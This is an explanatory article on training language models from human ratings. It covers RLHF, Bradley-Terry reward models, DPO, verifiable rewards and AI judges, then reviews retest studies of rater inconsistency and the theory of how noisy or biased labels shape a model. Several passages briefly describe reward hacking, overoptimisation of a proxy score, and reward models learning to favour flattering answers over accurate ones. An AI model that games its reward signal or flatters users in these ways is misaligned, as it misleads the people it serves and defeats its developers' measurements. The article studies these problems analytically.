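# Combining human ratings with objective metrics when human preferences are unstable

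## How models are trained on human ratings, and what other signals exist

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers apply it mostly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models first learn to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, and at that stage they continue text rather than answering questions. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, compares how two models continued a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with no further training, produced the right name and then continued with a jumble of dates and news items. Tülu 3 405B, an open model that had gone through the later stages of training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

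Those later stages need some measure of which answers are good. For most requests nobody can write one down, so developers ask people, called raters, to score answers or pick the better of two. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answers that raters pick. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) list three assumptions behind this procedure: the rater has a preference, the rating task captures it, and combining ratings recovers the true signal when raters disagree. All three can fail. A rater who sees the same two answers a week later sometimes picks the other one, and how this affects the finished model depends on how training uses the ratings.

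### From comparisons to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version that became standard. OpenAI used it to turn its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors and first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers the contractors had written.

For each of about 33,000 prompts, a rater then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A ranking of four answers yields six preference labels, each recording a choice between two answers, and a ranking of nine yields 36.

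Next, the researchers fitted a reward model to the labels. This is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. To connect numbers with choices it uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater chooses A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

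Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. A gap of zero means that raters choose each answer half the time. A gap of 1.39 means that they choose the higher-scoring answer 80% of the time, because $e^{1.39}$ is about 4 and odds of four to one are 80%. Gaps also add up, so if A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the formula implies that A beats C 94% of the time. It cannot represent raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

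Training fits the reward model by minimising a penalty, which for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. With a gap of 1.39 in favour of A, the penalty is 0.22 if the rater picked A and 1.61 if the rater picked B. Over many labels, the average penalty is lowest when the gap matches the frequencies in the data, so an 80/20 split pulls the gap towards 1.39 and a 60/40 split pulls it towards 0.41. Inconsistent ratings therefore make the gap smaller. If every rater prefers A but answers at random 40% of the time, A wins 80% of comparisons, just as it would if A were only moderately better and the raters were careful.

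The last stage is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers to fresh prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No rater labels the answers at this stage. To keep the model near its starting point, the training subtracts a charge for drifting away:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

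Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ gives the probability of that answer under the model in training, and $\pi_0$ gives its probability under the model before this stage. The constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start loses $2.3\beta$ points. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier OpenAI experiment, used the same kind of penalty. It guards against overoptimisation, where the score on a proxy rises while true quality falls. The reward model is only an estimate of what raters would say, and with enough optimisation the language model will find answers where the estimate is too high.

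Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and raters who had supplied no training data showed about the same preference. On tasks where the answer should have stuck to a given text, InstructGPT models made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% versus 41%). Anyone arguing against training on ratings has to account for results like these, although the main measure of success was also human ratings.

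### Direct preference optimisation

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the variant, usually shortened to DPO, and it rests on a piece of algebra that *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) retraces. With the drift charge in place, the best possible model has a known form: take each answer's starting probability, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that for the reward gives

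$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. The language model can then be trained directly on the preference labels, with a loss that raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones and still keeps the model close to the starting model. DPO saves a good deal of engineering, but it keeps the labels and the Bradley-Terry assumption, so unstable labels still affect the model.

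### Other sources of reward

Human ratings are expensive, and models can also train on other signals. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward methods, divides reward sources into human feedback and automated feedback. Its automated sources include trained judge models, fixed rules, knowledge bases, and tools such as compilers.

A verifiable reward is a score from an automatic check, such as a program that compares the model's final answer to a maths problem with the known one, or unit tests that run on its code. Some instructions about form can also be checked this way. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, from the course that accompanies the RLHF Book, gives the example of a request to describe the ocean in all lowercase, which a line of code can verify. A developer can also use this check to create preference labels without human raters, by sampling one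 answer with the lowercase instruction and one without, then recording the lowercase answer as preferred. Training on verifiable rewards got its present name from the Tülu 3 project in late 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made it famous with its R1 model. How widely the method applies depends on what people ask for. In the InstructGPT prompts, classification and question answering made up about 18% of use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The mix has probably changed since 2022, but a large share of requests still has no answer that a program can check.

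An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares answers in place of a person. The RLHF Book reprints a well-known judging prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. The prompt lists qualities for the judge to consider (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail) but doesn't specify how much each should count. It also instructs the judge to ignore the order and length of the two answers, and to end by choosing one or declaring a tie. A written rubric is more specific because it divides the judgment into separate items. For a question about a medicine, a rubric might give two points for naming the dangerous interaction and one for advising a call to a pharmacist. Developers can use the judge's verdicts as scores, or as preference labels for training an ordinary reward model.

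Behavioural signals come from what users do in a live product. The simplest is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer, which Lambert describes as a single bit. A user who clicks it has seen only one answer and has chosen to vote, whereas a paid rater giving preference labels compares answers and must choose on every item.

### What "objective" means for a metric

A metric is objective if a fixed procedure gives the same answer the same score every time. The lowercase check meets this definition, and so does a unit test that always runs under the same conditions. An AI judge meets it only partly, because language models choose their words with some randomness and the verdict can change from run to run. Developers commonly turn the randomness down to reduce this variation. Thumbs-up votes don't meet the definition, even though counting them is mechanical, because users can vote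 differently on the same answer.

By this definition, a finished reward model is also objective. Its weights are fixed, so it always gives the same text the same score, even if all its training labels were random. A metric can be objective in this sense, as a word count is, and still measure something nobody asked for. Code can pass every unit test and still be unreadable or solve a problem the user did not have. If the tests have a gap, training can also lead to reward hacking, in which the model being trained scores well by exploiting a flaw in the signal instead of doing the task.

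Lambert makes a similar complaint about the benchmarks developers use to compare reward models, calling accuracy on them "a proxy for a proxy". This accuracy measures how often the reward model agrees with recorded choices. Those choices stand in for what people want, and developers ultimately care about the language model trained with the reward model.

### Three kinds of instability

When a rater gives a different answer to the same question, at least three things may have happened.

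A rating may be inconsistent for random reasons, such as the rater being tired, misreading a line or clicking the wrong button. The extreme case is a non-attitude, an answer from someone who holds no opinion on the matter. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people answered the same survey question almost at random when interviewers came back months later. Ghafouri and colleagues found a similar case in PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, where one rater scored the same stock reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A stable opinion of the reply is hard to square with those scores, though they may have depended on what else the rater had just seen.

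Ratings can also be unstable because they depend on wording or context. Psychologists use the term "constructed preferences" for preferences that people form while answering, based on whatever the question makes salient. In the standard demonstration, some people are told that a treatment has "90% survival" and others that it has "10% mortality", and the two groups choose differently even though the facts are identical. In PRISM, one rater gave a chatbot's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points once and 54 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply looked balanced on one day and evasive on the other. Both reactions are reasonable and carry some information about what the rater cares about. A rater who picks A in three contexts out of four has a weak preference for A, and training on that preference can be defensible, but training on a reaction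 to surface wording is not. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that raters did not notice when experimenters swapped their recorded preferences.

Finally, the rater may have changed their mind. If the change lasts, it is preference drift, and the new answer is as genuine as the old one. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, show how hard this is to recognise. They asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in several sessions over up to two weeks, and included the same six pairs in every session. On average, 6–20% of the repeated answers changed. The people with the most stable answers relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered to them, or getting tired and taking shortcuts. Their choices are consistent with both explanations, and Keswani and colleagues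 conclude that researchers will also have to ask people for their reasons.

The cause of the instability matters because a remedy for one cause can do harm when applied to another. Purely random errors partly cancel out when developers collect more labels. The effect of a question's wording does not cancel out if every rater reads the same wording, so developers have to vary or fix the question. If a rater has really changed their mind, the old labels describe a view they no longer hold, and it makes sense to give recent labels more weight. If the rater was tired instead, giving recent labels more weight would favour the worst data.

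### Disagreement between people

Disagreement between raters is different from inconsistency in a single rater. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how often each would have repeated their own ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues point to the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another easy to act on. Raters who each apply their own meaning consistently can disagree on every item and still give the same ratings when asked again.

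Disagreement between raters and inconsistency within each rater can look the same in preference labels. If eight of ten raters always choose A and two always choose B, the labels split 80/20, which gives a score gap of 1.39. Ten raters who each choose A 80% of the time produce the same split and the same gap. Only the first group contains a minority with a settled view, which a developer might want to serve with a different answer. Distinguishing the two cases requires showing the same rater the same item more than once, and most preference datasets don't include such repeats.

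### Two claims to test

It doesn't follow from the formulas that training on ratings alone degrades when the ratings are unstable, or that adding other sources (automatic checks, AI judges, behavioural data) improves the result, though critics of the standard pipeline claim both. Some instability may average out across tens of thousands of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or down-weighting inconsistent raters yields a better reward model. An added signal also brings its own errors into training, and these may be more consistent than a tired rater's and harder to notice.

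## Repeat-rating studies of how often people contradict themselves

Survey researchers and psychologists studied inconsistent answers decades before anyone trained a chatbot, and they found more than one cause. Many of the people Converse wrote about in 1964 seem to have had no opinion to repeat when the interviewer came back. Ghafouri and colleagues recount later questionnaire research that supports this. Results shift dramatically when researchers add a "don't know" option, so some people evidently answer only because they were asked.

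Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described a different contradiction in 1971, after asking people to choose between two gambles and also to put a price on each. Many people chose the gamble with a good chance of a modest prize but put a higher price on the one with a small chance of a large prize. Such preference reversals depend on how the question is asked, and they can occur even if a person answers each kind of question the same way every time. They became part of the case for constructed preferences, the view Slovic set out in 1995 that people often have no complete ranking of their options to consult.

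A retest can help tell these cases apart. Someone with no opinion should repeat a two-way choice only about half the time. Someone who builds a preference on the spot should repeat it more often when nearly every consideration favours one option than when several compete.

### Kidney choices repeated over two weeks

In their kidney study, Keswani and colleagues deliberately varied the number of competing considerations. Participants made 60 choices in each session, which took about 22 minutes. They saw eight facts about each patient: child dependents, years of life to be gained, years on the waiting list, expected working hours, drinking before diagnosis, past violent crimes, weight, and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Six pairs of patients came up twice per session. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the positions of the two patients each time so that participants would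 not recognise the repeats.

Two of the six pairs were easy, with seven of the eight facts favouring the same patient. In two more, two facts favoured each patient and the other four were equal. In the last two, four facts favoured each patient. One of these hard pairs compared a patient with no convictions and nine years on the waiting list with a patient who had four children, five more years of life to gain and two serious crimes.

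Of 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and 404 of those completed at least three sessions. The analysis covers these 404, of whom 132 completed all five. People who return for a third session are probably more conscientious than people who drop out, so the results may understate how often the average rater contradicts themselves.

For each repeated pair, the researchers calculated how often a participant chose their most common pick of patient. They call this share response stability. The 6–20% of answers that changed are those that differed from the participant's most common pick, averaged for each pair, and the easy pairs were at the low end.

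Random choices would average less than 50% instability, because whichever patient a person picks more often counts as their usual answer. Someone choosing at random would score about 34% on average for a pair they saw six times, and about 38% for one they saw ten times. The least stable pairs in that range, at 20%, are therefore a little over halfway between perfect repetition and pure chance. Instability is also lower than the rate at which two answers to the same pair disagree. A person who gives their usual answer 80% of the time will contradict themselves 32% of the time when asked twice ($2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2$).

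Instability was higher when a participant found the pair difficult or seemed to weigh more facts, and modestly higher when the participant took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that instability is not just random noise and has something to do with how people deliberate. But the Bradley-Terry formula, which treats choices as noisy, also implies more reversals when two options have similar scores. So the link with difficulty shows little more than that careless clicking at a constant rate can't explain all the instability. The link is also partly built into the measure, because the researchers estimated difficulty from a model of each participant's other answers. Random answering shrinks the weights in such a model, which makes every pair look difficult.

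The pairs on which participants disagreed with one another were also the pairs on which individuals changed their own answers. Researchers who have no repeated items could therefore use disagreement between raters, which many datasets record, as a rough warning of where people would change their answers on a retest.

### Changes in how people decide

A changed answer on a close pair doesn't necessarily mean that a person has changed how they decide. Their way of deciding can also change without reversing any of six particular answers. To detect such hidden changes, the researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's 60 answers from each session. They then used the models from two sessions to predict answers for 10,000 random pairs and measured how often the predictions matched, after correcting for chance. If chance alone gives 50% agreement and the models agree on 80%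 of pairs, this model stability is 0.6. It fell as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

The researchers then split participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups.

| Repeated answers | Fitted models | People | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied increasingly on the fact they considered most important |
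| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Same trend, starting from a wider mix of facts |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many facts throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most facts and kept changing their weights |

The 153 people in the last row may have weighed the facts afresh each time, or some of them may hardly have weighed the facts at all. Someone who clicks at random through 60 questions still produces a fitted model, with weights spread by chance over all eight facts, and the weights will be spread differently in the next session. These 153 people answered faster than the 55 people with unstable answers and stable models, which is weak evidence that some of them were hardly weighing the facts.

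Participants who finished all five sessions also scored how much each fact had influenced them. The gap between these scores and the fitted weights was largest among people with stable answers, who reported being influenced by facts that had barely affected their choices. The difference between groups was of borderline significance (p = 0.05), and it disappeared when participants ranked the facts instead of scoring them. Still, the result suggests that the reasons Keswani and colleagues want researchers to collect will need checking too.

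### Unstable people are harder to predict

The researchers next trained AI models to predict choices they had held back. With a small Bradley-Terry network for each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the group with unstable answers and unstable models than in the group where both were stable. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on half of everyone's answers pooled together, and the gap was only 5 percentage points. Pooling isn't a remedy, though, because the pooled model made more errors than the individual models in every group, including the stable one.

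Some of the 0.16 error is unavoidable because the answers held back for testing come from the same inconsistent people. If someone picks a given patient 80% of the time, even a perfect model of that person will miss the other 20%. A high error rate on such a person doesn't mean that the model learned the wrong preference.

In the least stable group, models trained on the first, third and fourth sessions made more errors as the number of choices since training grew. For the second session, the trend fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). If people had wavered at a constant rate around a fixed view, a model trained on Monday's answers would have done equally badly on Wednesday's and on next week's. Something about these people therefore changed within two weeks, although it could have been their views or the care they took.

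### Repeated scores for chatbot answers

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were. Both datasets use a scale that runs up to 100. The researchers used software to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart.

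By that rule, 240 of 673 pairs in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. For PRISM, the main count is 136 of 683 pairs (20%), but the paper also reports a rate of 56% for the typical rater, and a robustness check at the same similarity threshold found 55% of 43,933 pairs inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues do not reconcile these figures.

A bigger problem with the PRISM rate is that the search matched prompts but not answers. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. A rater who gives 80 to one answer and 50 to a different answer to the same question is doing what the task requires. Neither 20% nor 55% is therefore a reliable measure of how often people contradict themselves.

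In the 44 cleanest cases, the prompt, the answer and the model were all the same, but the scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers classed 25 of these cases (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, four as failures of the rating task, and one as a real but unsettled view. One person scored an accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache at 89 and later at 15. In a case classed as a task failure, the chatbot had only repeated the user's question, and the rater scored it 1 one time and 47 another.

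All 44 cases entered the analysis because their scores differed by at least 15 points, so 57% is a share of the contradictions found. The share of all ratings that are non-attitudes can't be calculated, because the paper doesn't report how many identical repeats received matching scores.

Ghafouri and colleagues' evidence that the categories capture something real is also partly circular, because they considered the type of content when assigning the labels, along with whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They cite the fact that all 18 contradictions about greetings, thanks and the like were classed as non-attitudes, while none of the 18 about subjective, value-laden or task-based requests were. A rater who has a view but briefly stops paying attention would also give the same scores as a rater with no view.

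### Same request, different wording

In PluriHarms nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared each rater's scores on similar prompts with different wording. They found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three equivalent. Across those three pairs, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. The rate was 5% for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 22% for two questions about finding weaknesses in an app, and 24% for two requests to manipulate a nuclear reactor. One rater scored the two reactor prompts 100 and 0.

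The app and reactor pairs have similar contradiction rates but seem to involve different problems. Average harm scores for the two reactor prompts were 80 and 65, so raters as a group judged one wording more harmful. For the app prompts, individual raters' scores changed widely but in both directions, so the averages were almost equal, at 48 and 49. Adding raters would make the app averages more reliable but would not remove the gap between the reactor prompts.

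The wordings may not have been equivalent. One of the app prompts includes a statement that the researcher will not exploit the weaknesses, while the other includes a request for detailed steps. A rater could score the second as more harmful without being inconsistent. A single researcher judged whether the wordings were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that independent validation would help.

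In the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be clearly worse, but 7.9% of scores went the wrong way by more than 15 points. One person gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. This is hard to explain as a reasonable difference in interpretation, although the rater could have misread the scale. In a small survey the researchers ran themselves, two of 15 participants (about 13%) shifted their scores by 15 points or more between equivalent wordings.

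### Do inconsistent raters lean one way?

Rater inconsistency matters more if it skews scores in one direction, and Ghafouri and colleagues claim that it does. They report that more consistent raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and that the correlation between inconsistency and mean harm score was −0.65. If this is right, treating all raters alike makes the combined verdict too permissive.

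However, the claim rests on how much each rater's scores varied across prompts on the same theme, such as privacy or self-harm, rather than on a retest. The researchers divided this variation by the variation expected in a random sample of the same number of that rater's scores. A low ratio counts as consistency, but prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, and a careful rater should score them differently.

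The scale's upper limit could also produce some of the correlation by itself. Suppose a lenient rater scores five prompts in each of three themes, giving 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 in each of two serious themes and 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 in a mild one. A strict rater agrees on the order of harm but scores every prompt 30 points higher, up to the maximum of 100. The strict rater's scores in each serious theme are then 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100. Neither rater has contradicted themselves, yet the average inconsistency ratio is 0.31 for the lenient rater and 0.24 for the strict one, because the limit compresses the strict rater's scores in two of the three themes.

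Dividing by each rater's overall variation removes only some of this effect. If most prompts in a dataset are fairly harmful, strict raters will still tend to look consistent. It is unclear whether the ceiling could account for a correlation as strong as −0.65, and the paper reports no analysis separating the two explanations. Showing the same raters the same prompts again would be a better test.

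The claim that 18.6% of majority harm verdicts flip after filtering depends on the same ratio. In the simulation, the researchers drew five raters at a time and called a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above the midpoint. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The paper doesn't show how 18.6% follows from these counts. It also doesn't compare them with how many verdicts would flip after removing a random half of the raters. Some would, because the verdict on a borderline prompt depends on which five raters are drawn. If the consistent raters are simply the strict ones, the filter mostly replaces a mixed panel with a strict one.

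Age, education, politics, psychological traits and similar variables explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency. The theme of the prompt explained more than four times as much variance as the identity of the rater. The flaws of the ratio apply here too, but these results give little support to the idea that developers can solve the problem of inconsistency by screening out a certain kind of person.

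### Objections and replies

Ghafouri and colleagues reply to the objection that raters are merely inattentive by arguing that contradictions persist among people who pass attention checks. The kidney study partly supports them, since all 404 participants had passed such checks. But the checks were very easy, because one of the patients would gain no years of life and was certain to reject the kidney. A better guide to inattention is the instability on easy repeated pairs, which was as low as 6%. If people make careless errors equally often on easy and hard pairs, those errors explain at most about a third of the 20% instability seen on hard pairs.

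A second objection is that errors average out over many labels. The reply is that some errors are systematic, such as the 15-point gap between the two reactor prompts. But one pair of prompts is weak evidence for a claim about training on ratings in general.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that different causes of noise need different remedies, and that the remedy for non-attitudes is to drop the answer or give it less weight. This is their reply to the possible objection that a better statistical model could absorb the noise, for example by estimating how reliable each rater is. They accept that such models exist. They also reply with a weaker claim about direction, but their argument about remedies doesn't depend on it.

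They propose repeating small sets of items instead of running a full retest, to address the complaint about cost. They also respond to those who expect verifiable rewards to replace human ratings, pointing out that safety training, personalisation and evaluation still rely on human judgment. They concede that nobody yet knows how common these problems are across real training datasets, or how much they harm the finished models.

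### Smaller retests from 2026

Two recent papers on other subjects included retests. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is about whether people like chatbot answers that draw on stored personal information. Its 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to that information and one without. Ten came back three days later and judged the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

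We would expect that much agreement from people who give their usual answer 80% of the time, which is about the rate for the least stable kidney pairs. The researchers had selected pairs of answers that differed substantially. However, the scale included "about the same", and a move to that option counted as a failure to repeat, so not every change was a reversal.

Participants who had called an answer "much better" repeated their preference 74% of the time, against 59% for "slightly better". The gap could be due to chance, since the groups had only 46 and 29 comparisons respectively, but it fits the kidney results. Because of this gap, the researchers kept only the clear preferences for their main tests, 291 of 673. Filtering like this makes the remaining labels more stable but discards more than half of the stated preferences.

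The other retest found much steadier raters. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated the similarity of pairs of chatbot answers on a five-point scale. Each person saw three pairs again later in the same sitting, with the order of the two answers swapped. Of the 24 repeated ratings of overall similarity, 16 were identical and eight differed by one point. Ratings of meaning and of form were even steadier.

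Judging similarity is probably easier than judging quality, and the raters saw only a dozen or so items before repeating a rating, so they had little time to forget their first answer. Whether ratings look stable also depends on how large a change researchers count as inconsistent. A third of the overall ratings moved by one step on the five-point scale. That is a quarter of the scale's range, or 25 points out of 100, which Ghafouri and colleagues would have counted as inconsistent.

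The raters in this study also disagreed with one another a good deal about meaning, even though each mostly repeated their own ratings. Their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

### Scoring answers versus comparing them

The way a rater records a judgment can change the judgment, as it did with the gambles. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected human judgments of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, in two formats. In one, people scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. In the other, they saw two answers and picked the better one or called them equal. The paper then converted the separate scores into comparisons, so that a 5 beats a 4, and checked whether the two formats agreed.

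The two formats agreed in 41% of 500 comparisons. Most of the roughly 60% disagreement that the paper headlines involves ties. In 45% of the comparisons, one format produced a winner and the other a tie. The formats picked opposite winners in 14%, which is about a third of the comparisons where both produced a winner. The researchers collected the two kinds of judgment independently, so if different people supplied them, some of these reversals are ordinary disagreement between people rather than self-contradiction.

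Ties were more common with separate scores (41%) than with direct comparisons (31%), which makes sense because about 80% of the scores were above 4, leaving only three values to distinguish most of the answers. When preferences reversed, people seem to have paid attention to different things. In one example, people comparing two answers side by side liked the denser one and found the other dull, but people scoring the answers separately marked the dense one down for not following the instructions.

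The format also affected which trained system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on separate scores and another on comparisons, using labels from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo because human labels were too expensive at that scale. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. When people compared the results with answers from another OpenAI model, Alpaca won 34% of the time without selection, 39% with the reward model trained on scores, and 45% with the one trained on comparisons. When people scored the answers separately instead, the gains were 5 points with the reward model trained on scores and 4.3 with the one trained on comparisons, so training on comparisons no longer had an advantage.

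The models are old now, but the problem isn't specific to them. If a developer trains a system on comparisons and also evaluates it with comparisons, the results may partly reflect how well the system suits that format. Asking the same rater to repeat the same comparison would not reveal this.

### Short intervals and missing repeats

All of these retests cover short periods. The kidney study ran for up to two weeks, the memory study had a three-day gap, and the similarity study completed each retest within one sitting. Keswani's team expects larger changes over longer periods, which is plausible, but these figures can't be extended to months or years. A 20% contradiction rate over a few days could stay at 20% if people are wavering on close calls, or grow steadily if they are changing their minds.

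The kidney choices were also hypothetical, and laypeople made them. Transplant doctors, who face such decisions at work, might choose more consistently, or they might weigh more facts and contradict themselves more often. The memory study is closer to ordinary chatbot use because people judged answers to their own questions, but it retested only ten people.

Better figures would require datasets designed to include repeat ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because, in each dataset, the same person had rated similar prompts. Nobody can calculate response instability from a dataset without repeats, so a developer who trains on one has to guess how unstable its ratings are.

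## What theory says unstable ratings do to a trained model

Knowing how often raters contradict themselves isn't enough to predict how their labels will affect a model, because the cause of the errors also matters. If 15% of labels are wrong because raters clicked the wrong button, the reward model will usually still rank the answers correctly, but it may not if the same share are wrong because unsure raters picked the friendlier answer. A simple calculation using the Bradley-Terry formula shows how large the difference can be.

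### Random flips

Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, but a random 15% of the labels record the opposite choice. A then wins 71% of the recorded comparisons (0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15), and the inferred score gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.90, but A still scores higher. In general, a flip rate of $\varepsilon$ multiplies the win rate's distance from 50% by $1-2\varepsilon$, which is 0.7 here, so the majority choice stays the same at any flip rate below 50%.

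Random flips make labels less informative. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) proves this for a method of reinforcement learning from comparisons, where randomly flipping a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels multiplies the average update by $1-2\varepsilon$ but doesn't reduce the variation between labels. With 15% of labels flipped, a developer needs about twice as many labels to get an equally clear signal ($1/0.7^2 \approx 2$). In an experiment from *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and the results followed the same trend as with clean labels, though a little less closely. The paper's theory predicts the trend under noise only when there are more comparisons.

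The order of two answers is safe from random flips if raters compared them directly, but flips can reverse an order that the reward model has to infer through other answers. Suppose A beats C 95% of the time, B beats D 80% of the time, and D beats C 80% of the time. A's score is 2.94 above C's and B's is 2.77 above C's, so A ranks first. If 15% of the ratings are flipped at random, A's score is only 1.48 above C's, while B's is 1.79 above. B now ranks first because flips shrink one large gap more than two moderate gaps combined. InstructGPT's raters ranked all the answers to a prompt together, which avoids this problem within a prompt.

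Real raters probably make more mistakes when two options are close, as participants in the kidney study seem to have done. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates such raters by dividing every score gap by a "temperature". Doubling the temperature halves every gap, so raters who labelled a pair correctly 90% of the time would now do so 75% of the time. All gaps shrink in the same proportion, so the whole ranking stays the same, including any part that the reward model has to infer.

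Smaller gaps also make the finished language model favor higher-scoring answers less strongly. The best possible model weights answers by $e^{r/\beta}$, so shrinking all the scores has the same effect as raising $\beta$. If A and B start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 1, a gap of 1.39 gives A 80% of their combined probability, while a gap of 0.90 gives it 71%. The developer could undo this by lowering $\beta$ to 0.65. Another option is to use a noise-robust training method. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves a guarantee for one family of these methods at any flip rate below 50%.

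### Errors that favour one kind of answer

Suppose raters are careless on 30% of labels, and when careful they choose an accurate answer over a flattering one 60% of the time. If they choose at random when careless, the accurate answer wins 57% of comparisons and keeps the higher score. If they always pick the flattering answer when careless, the accurate answer wins only 42% (0.7 × 0.6), and the reward model learns to score flattery higher.

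Collecting more labels makes this mistake more likely. The flattering answer wins the majority vote about 79% of the time with 25 labels, about 95% with 101, and more than 99.9% with 401. A developer who looked only at the statistical uncertainty would grow more confident in the flattering answer with more labels.

Some directional errors are easy to cancel. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* also covers raters who sometimes pick whichever item they see first. This bias adds a term that depends only on the order of presentation, so showing each answer first half the time removes it on average. Shuffling the order does not remove a preference for flattery or length, because that preference is a reaction to the answer itself.

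A retest wouldn't necessarily catch this bias either, because a rater who always picks the flattering answer is perfectly consistent. Labels with low response instability can therefore still be badly biased, and a filter that keeps only consistent raters could even make the bias worse.

### Preferences that drift

When preferences change, a developer has to decide how far back to go when using labels. Suppose raters compare two styles of answer 1,000 times a month, and the share preferring the first style rises by one percentage point a month. The developer estimates the current share by averaging the labels from the last $T$ months.

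A longer window contains more labels, so the variance of the average falls. Near a 50% win rate, it is $0.25/(1000T)$. But the labels in the window are $T/2$ months old on average, so the estimate lags $0.005T$ behind the current share. The expected squared error is

$$\frac{0.25}{1000T} + (0.005T)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $T^3 = 5$, so the best window is about 1.7 months, with a typical error of 1.5 percentage points. Using a full year of labels instead of only the last two weeks adds 11,500 labels but raises the typical error from 2.2 points to 6.

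Collecting labels faster reduces the error less when preferences drift. Increasing the rate tenfold, to 10,000 labels a month, roughly halves the error to 0.7 points, with a best window of 0.8 months. Without drift, the same increase would cut the error by more than two-thirds.

The calculation assumes that the developer knows how fast preferences are moving. A monthly average based on 1,000 labels has a standard error of 1.6 points, so the developer needs about five months of data to detect a one-point monthly trend at two standard errors. If the trend is steady, the developer can make the old labels useful again by fitting a line through them and extending it to the present, but this fails if the trend stops or reverses.

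Son, Bankes and colleagues (*Right Now, Wrong Then*, 2025) analyse a variant of DPO in which each label's weight shrinks by a constant factor with each time step. They separate the error caused by too little data from the error caused by lagging behind changing preferences. The right discount depends on the total drift, which they assume has a known upper limit. They prove that the shortfall in reward is at most proportional to $n^{-1/4}$ for $n$ labels, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ in standard results without drift. Halving this bound therefore takes 16 times as many labels instead of four. The proof covers a simplified class of models, and the actual shortfall may be smaller than the bound.

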